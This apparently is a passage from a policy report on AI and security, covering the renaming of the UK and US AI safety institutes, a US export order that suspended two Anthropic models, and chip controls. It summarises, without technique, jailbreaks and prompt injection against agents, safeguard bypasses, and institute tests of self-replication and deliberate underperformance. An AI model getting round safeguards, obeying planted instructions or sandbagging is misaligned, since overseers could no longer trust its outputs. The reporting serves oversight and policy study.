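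AI companies already report some users to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). That is a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size, so the company is evidently selective. Tumbler Ridge is an obvious argument for reporting more people. But people also tell chatbots about violent thoughts when they are ill, angry or writing fiction, and some may stop asking for help if they expect to be reported.

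Byman and Subrahmanian worry that officials may trust a computer's threat score even when the evidence behind it is weak, and that poorly designed systems could make existing discrimination worse. Governments may also require less evidence against foreigners entering the country than against citizens. In the long run, governments could start monitoring political opponents with surveillance systems built to catch terrorists. Mali's phone surveillance platform was designed to avoid the country's court-order requirement, which suggests that such abuse is plausible.

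They recommend judicial review of AI surveillance and independent audits of the companies that sell it. Audits could measure false alarms before an agency buys a system, and judges could require more than a high score from the system before approving a search. Neither measure would help much in a country where the courts don't constrain the intelligence services. Both measures would also slow some investigations, which is a serious drawback when an attack is close.

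### The political response

Maggie Hassan, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, requested GAO's investigation. "We need to act now," she told reporters when GAO released its report on 18 November. The Democrats have won control of Congress, and Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks.

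Hassan also said that if Congress does nothing, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. GAO's results don't establish that, because the investigators tested only the planning. Even if her prediction came true, it wouldn't necessarily show that AI had made the attacker more capable. The same applies to the NCSC's ransomware forecast.

So far the response is quite restrained. A hearing is a normal part of a legislature's work, not the kind of exceptional measure that securitisation theorists describe. It could also produce better evidence if senators asked the companies how often they find people planning attacks, how many they report, and whether GAO's methods still work on current models.

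Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, has considered whether the country's terrorism laws are adequate for generative AI. He identified seven categories of possible harm in the *IRTL Annual Report 2023*.

American rules alone wouldn't cover every model that terrorists use. Former Boko Haram members named a Chinese chatbot as well as American ones, and *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports calls for the two countries to act together. Open-weight models are a harder problem because their users don't need an account that a company could suspend or report to the police. Byman and Subrahmanian found that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, was hosting 368,944 text-generation models in May 2026. Most are probably much weaker than the chatbots GAO tested.

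## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, and each dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both governments said they wanted to concentrate on national security. The British institute was already doing that, so its work changed less than the new name suggests, though ministers did rule out a focus on bias. The American change was more openly meant to help the country's AI industry.

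### The original British plan

The British plan comes from a paper that the technology department presented to Parliament, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Under the heading "Evaluation priorities", the department listed four subjects for the institute's early tests:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or disinformation
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
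- the safety and security of AI systems, such as how well their safeguards work
- loss of human control

The department defined AI safety as preventing many kinds of harm, deliberate or accidental, including social and economic harm. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack. But when ministers put "security" in the institute's name in 2025, they mostly meant protecting the public from people who misuse AI.

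The institute grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. DSIT promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model.

### Kyle's announcement and letter

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute was already doing little work on bias.

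Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. On the same day, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the NCSC and the rest of the national security community. He told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

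The letter also covers dangers that don't involve a hostile actor. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks could come from the models themselves, and wrote that the government could not ignore them. Loss of control therefore remained a concern after the renaming, although it is at least as speculative as many of the societal harms.

Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He cited a grant scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as their developers claim.

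### Who took over the work on bias

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was small and nearly finished by the time of Kyle's letter. It provided just over £465,000 for tackling bias and discrimination in AI systems, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) shows that it closed to applicants on 13 December 2023, more than 14 months before the letter.

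Some of the work was still going on. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of public contracts, lists a £37,040 contract with King's College London under the scheme that ended on 31 March 2025. That November, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, described the scheme to Parliament in the past tense. He added that equality and data protection law already applies to AI, and that the government was helping regulators identify and address bias.

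The scheme's budget was less than half a percent of the taskforce's initial £100 million, though that comparison is a little unfair because the institute would have spent only part of its money on bias. The scheme paid for solutions to real-world examples of bias, which is useful but doesn't replace government tests of frontier models.

AI assurance had more funding. The government's 2025 plan for the assurance industry included an £11 million innovation fund, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Assurance can include checks for bias, but it also covers areas such as security and reliability, so the size of the fund is little guide to how much went to bias checks.

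The department had also just broken up its own data ethics team. The founding paper of 2023 named this team, then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as one whose work the institute's societal tests would build on. In January 2025, weeks before the Munich announcement, the team, by then the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, wrote in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that other parts of the department would absorb its work. Murray (2025), a minister, later told Parliament that the team's work on algorithmic transparency and responsible data use in the public sector had moved to the Government Digital Service. Much of the work may have continued, but no single team was responsible for it any longer.

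### Full Fact's objection and the department's reply

The fact-checking charity Full Fact objected immediately. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*. He argued that security and transparency support each other, and warned that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would be leaving those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

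In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the best-known Dutch case, tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because their software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

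The Dutch case shows how serious bias can be, but it also weakens the argument for having this institute work on it. The tax office used fairly simple software, years before ChatGPT. An institute that tests frontier models probably wouldn't have examined it, whereas a data protection regulator could have.

*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, by Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using frontier AI in defence. But Khlaaf feared that military systems would be declared safe after superficial checks, before they were ready, and wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. That independence is difficult for the British institute because it needs companies' permission to test their models.

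The department told UKTN that "bias and freedom of speech have never been priorities for the Institute." This is fair about freedom of speech, which wasn't among the four founding priorities, but wrong about bias, because the department had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under those priorities.

Other early documents contradict it. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the new body would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In its third progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts. Early test results that it published in February 2024 included examples of biased outputs.

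The department has a better case if "priorities" means the subjects that mattered most. Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government wrote in its *AI Safety Summit introduction* that existing international and domestic processes were the best way to deal with bias, discrimination and misinformation. That document was about the summit, but it suggests that ministers already saw these as problems for others to handle.

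The institute's early grants also suggest that bias, though an official priority, probably ranked well below weapons, hacking and loss of control. In October 2024 the institute offered an initial £4 million for research into AI risks, rising to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. The government presented the scheme mainly as protection against deepfakes, misinformation, cyberattacks and failures of AI in important sectors.

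### What the British institute did next

The table follows the four founding priorities through Kyle's letter and into the institute's later work.

| Founding priority, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Published work since the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Main focus, with a new criminal misuse team | Tests of hacking, chemistry and biology |
| Societal impacts | Bias and freedom of speech excluded from the focus | Studies of persuasion, emotional dependence and AI agents in finance |
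| Safety and security of AI systems | Tests of open and closed models from any country | Attempts to get past companies' safeguards |
| Loss of control | Kept as a possible future danger | Tests of self-replication and deliberate underperformance |

The first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each. Its themes were protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Like Kyle's letter, the fund covered both security and loss of control.

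Ministers continued to describe the institute in these terms. In *AI Security Institute* (October 2025), Lloyd listed the institute's subjects as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. She didn't mention societal impacts, which the institute was still studying.

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. Most of the report concerns security. In one study, people without scientific training wrote plans for a difficult laboratory procedure, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. This result is evidence that AI helps people plan the procedure, but not that it helps them carry it out.

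The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was getting harder. Getting answers to prohibited biology questions took 10 minutes of expert time with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Safeguards on other subjects were often much weaker.

For the report's chapter on societal impacts, the institute chose effects closely linked to what models can do and left out "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The chapter has sections on political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure, but none on bias, discrimination or privacy.

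Some of the findings were reassuring. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But in randomised trials, researching political issues with a chatbot affected people's knowledge almost exactly as much as searching the internet did. Both increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation.

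Models designed to persuade were more worrying. Larger models changed people's views more, but training a model to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot that a campaign has trained to win votes may therefore mislead people, even if a similar one is harmless when someone uses it to look up a policy.

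In a representative survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. When a popular companion chatbot stopped working, users of its Reddit forum posted more than 30 times as often as usual, and many described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to the chatbot than most users, so their reaction shows that strong dependence exists but not how common it is.

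The institute continued its persuasion research in 2026. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June, Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A foreign government could use persuasive AI to influence an election, and a fraudster could use it to steal money, so this research fits the new name well. Emotional dependence is a much weaker fit because it can cause harm without anyone intending it.

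### How much changed in Britain

For most of the institute's work, the renaming was a change of emphasis. It had tested models for hacking and biological risks from the start, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the announcement that its focus had always been on security. The institute added a team on criminal misuse, developed closer ties with defence and intelligence bodies, and continued its research on loss of control. In May 2026 it signed a partnership with its Australian counterpart, which still has "Safety" in its name, to share research and information on frontier models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

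The change was substantive for bias. The government withdrew a written commitment and named as a substitute a scheme that had already stopped accepting applicants. It is less clear how much research this ended, because a list of priorities doesn't show how many people were working on each one. The loss may have been mostly of future work. That could still matter, because employers, banks and public services use general-purpose models far more than they did in 2023, and the institute has access to unreleased models while outside researchers don't.

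The renaming gave the institute no new powers, but it has since become more central within government. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish the technology department and move AI policy and the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). By October the institute and the NCSC were planning how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

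### The American centre

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, following President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Its original tasks included developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content and testing models. By late 2024 it was already concentrating on security. It led a federal taskforce on AI and national security, and it worked with the British institute to test new Anthropic and OpenAI models for hacking and biological abilities.

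Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of rivals, look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

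The word "demonstrable" seems to require strong evidence, a standard that is hard to apply. Biological uplift is hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, yet the department gave biosecurity as an example. Discrimination by software is often easier to demonstrate, because researchers can submit identical job applications under different names and compare the results. The list of examples therefore reflects a decision about which harms matter as well as a standard of proof.

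In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that many organisations use. The administration didn't explicitly tell NIST to remove the management of harmful bias, which the framework treats as part of making AI trustworthy. The practical effect would depend on how NIST interpreted the instruction and whether organisations changed their own policies.

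The plan also told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The British government had excluded bias and freedom of speech from its institute's focus, but the American government still wanted its institute to study both in a rival's models.

CAISI published a major evaluation of Chinese models that autumn, comparing three from DeepSeek with four American ones. Its main security findings were:

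- AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.
- When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

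The first finding matters most to organisations that use DeepSeek, because a criminal could trick an AI agent into handing over their data. The second concerns hostile users, who could remove even good safeguards from an open-weight model. The third comes from a test of political bias that used narratives associated with the Chinese government, so it can't show how readily American models repeat misleading claims by their own government.

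Lutnick used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion because its department promotes American technology. The results may still be right, and other researchers can check many of them because DeepSeek publishes its models.

The British institute also tests Chinese models but presents the results differently. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the open models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a new hacking ability becomes available to almost anyone, whereas CAISI's figures show buyers which country's models to avoid.

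### Security, deregulation and relations with Washington

Both governments had a real security reason for the change. In his letter, Kyle cited a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and the institute's later results on its simulated networks were more dramatic than any it had seen when he wrote. A small institute also has good reason to specialise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. But these reasons don't fully explain why ministers singled out bias instead of just giving it less time.

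Deregulation explains the American change much better than the British one. Lutnick openly connected the new name with fewer limits on companies. The British institute had never been a regulator, so renaming it removed no rules. In October 2026 Narayan, by then AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which a government committed to deregulation would be unlikely to say. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* suggested that the British government was following the United States towards growth without much regulation, and the British announcement did promise economic growth and came with the Anthropic agreement.

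Washington's influence is harder to judge. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, which 60 countries endorsed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Kyle announced the new name three days after the summit.

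The British government said it didn't sign because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address harder questions about national security. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) praised American companies for leading the way on security risks. None of this shows that the US government asked for the name change. It seems likely that British ministers knew the US government would welcome the new name, and that this made an already attractive decision easier.

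If the renaming was meant to protect the British institute's access to American models, it had limited success. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

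The Straits Times reported that the administration reversed the request after 17 days and companies could again give the institute early access. The institute has no legal right to that access. Parliament could create one, Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, but a British law would be hard to enforce against an American company that the US government had told not to comply.

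## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an order backed by criminal penalties. Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The order went further than the White House's later request that companies delay the British institute's access to new American models. The department withdrew it after 18 days without publishing its evidence, so much more is publicly known about what the government did than about how dangerous the models were.

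### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way round one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

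At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users worldwide, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

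Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards. Officials seem to have trusted vetted users more than filters, since the government had approved each organisation that could use Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

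Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of dual-use technology. BIS can privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export by sending what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

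Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds he gave. One was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get the item. The other was a section of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

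Treating an AI model as the controlled item was also new. The Biden administration had tried to control the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Fable 5 users send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

It is doubtful whether answering that question is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But BIS wrote in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on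 the BIS website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The department's best reply may be that a rival with access could copy some of the technology through distillation, which Anthropic has complained about. But ordinary software raises a similar problem. Engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover that version. Harvard Law Review doubts that distillation should be treated differently.

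Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers the argument that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a cyberweapon. This would cover working attack code but not, for example, a translated letter. On this view, the government could demand better filters but could justify a complete ban only if the existing filters weren't good enough.

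The order also covered far more people than the regulation behind it seems to allow. The regulation concerns military intelligence services in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, whether or not they had any link to military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on those grounds.

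Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it did. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic chose to cooperate rather than challenge the order in court.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass of the safeguard made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

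Officials cited by Fox Business said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. This would be serious if true, because Anthropic had withheld those abilities from the public as too dangerous.

Anthropic denied this, saying the workaround had revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do that too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

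The two sides disagreed about how much uplift the workaround gave over other available models. On Anthropic's account it gave almost none, so removing Fable 5 protected nobody from it, while on the officials' account the uplift was large because no other public model had comparable abilities. The government could have done much to settle this factual question by publishing a summary of its evidence.

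The later evidence favours Anthropic. The company's main remedy was a new filter aimed at one technique, which suggests the workaround was limited, since one that exposed everything would have needed a bigger fix. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. But this is Anthropic's account of their view, and the company ran the comparison with other models itself.

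The government has a better argument for acting quickly. Officials learned of the problem within days of the launch, and they couldn't know whether someone would soon find a broader way round the safeguards. Anthropic itself expected someone eventually would. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This is a good reason for a short pause while experts check, but a weaker one for keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

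Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control. Under one, the government restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do more than other available models would. Under the other, a model's sensitive capability is enough to justify restricting it. The second is much easier to apply, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do, but it could cover almost every frontier model. Developers' risk reports contain a similar disagreement over baselines.

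The accounts of what happened on 12 June also conflict. Officials complained that Anthropic brushed off their first calls. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the government gave no details in its initial call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. It seems fairly clear that the government asked for a voluntary withdrawal and didn't get one. Anonymous sources disagree about whether Anthropic also refused to fix the problem.

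Hoefer mentions another possible motive, a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

### Objections from lawyers and members of Congress

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticized the government for not publishing the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The letter became public only through the press. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they ask what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return. They also ask whether the department skipped a consultation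 with other agencies and the public that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

The government had also singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in a dispute over military use of AI. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish.

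OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests that the concern wasn't only about Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The request came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received an order, with a threat of criminal penalties, after it had launched.

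The lack of a general standard is probably the most important objection, because it would apply even if Lutnick was right about Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if one narrow workaround were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. The British institute has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, which supports this argument. A usable standard would have to specify how bad a workaround must be to justify a recall. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests frontier models, but that there is still no published rule linking its findings to particular restrictions.

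Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block models. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block those that independent assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules for AI, the department may have no option except private orders to individual companies.

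### The commitments that ended it

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to looking for security risks and dealing with them, working with the government on procedures for releasing current and future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic described its side in more detail. It promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so the agencies can test the models and the safeguards before release. It also said it would share its reports on misuse before publishing them, set aside computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

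The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement burdens users around the world, including those who write defensive software. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic also updated its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. This would let the company exclude only foreigners if the government issued a similar order.

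Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticises what the settlement left out. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but he didn't define either condition. Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, and their exact terms have not been made public.

Anthropic is trying to supply part of the missing standard by drafting a scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for the severity of ways to get round safeguards. The scale would rate a technique by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools (essentially uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would presumably score low, at least on Anthropic's account of it. That is a reason for the government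 to have its own experts check the scores, because companies would be grading problems in products they want to keep selling.

### The order as securitisation

Three of the Copenhagen School's four elements fit the episode, but the audience does not. Lutnick declared the threat, with support from Sacks and other officials. The referent object was US security, which he said foreign military intelligence could use the models to harm. The exceptional measure was a worldwide ban that took effect without notice, under a power the department had never used.

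It isn't clear who the audience was, since Lutnick addressed a private letter to one company. Anthropic obeyed it while publicly rejecting its reasoning, so its compliance doesn't count as acceptance. The cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter weren't persuaded, and the four House members wanted evidence. By the theory's test, Lutnick's securitising move largely failed. The measure still took effect immediately, because a government that already has the legal power, or can plausibly claim it, doesn't need to persuade anyone first.

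Anthropic had made such an order somewhat more likely by telling the world that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that calls its product "a munition" can't be surprised when a government believes it. On 30 June, as the crisis ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, used similar language when he compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

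Some European lawmakers instead saw the United States, an ally, as the threat, and Europe's independence as what needed protecting. They described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

### Keeping chips from rivals

The June order departed from the usual American method of denying AI to rivals, which is to restrict the chips needed to train and run models. The Commerce Department began controlling exports of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022.

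In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. It let close allies buy advanced chips fairly freely, barred countries of concern from buying them, and set quotas for other countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

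The Trump administration then allowed some sales to China itself. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Sellers had to meet conditions, including testing by an American third party, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. Ball found the June order so strange because the same administration was willing to allow sales of advanced chips to China but wouldn't let British people use an American chatbot.

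Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad without buying any chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The department tried to close this gap in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters have to check who their customers are and who owns them. The rule doesn't apply to systems that recommend products or posts, because BIS doesn't consider them the same kind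 of threat. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, and formally repeals the diffusion rule.

The November rule avoids the main legal weakness of the June order. It controls the physical chips and makes the licence depend on whom the data centre serves, so BIS doesn't have to treat remote access as an export.

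| | June order | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Access to two AI models | Shipments of advanced chips |
| Who is meant to lose access | All foreign nationals | Mainly companies based in China and other embargoed countries |
| Who has to comply | Anthropic | Exporters, data centres and chip manufacturers |
| How companies learned of it | A private letter | A published rule, open to comments for 60 days |
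| Duration | 18 days | In force since 19 November |

The process was still hurried, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into force before reading any comments. It was also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS acknowledges in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). But the rule gives every company the same published requirements, which Anthropic's competitors didn't have in June.

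### Computing power as a measure of danger

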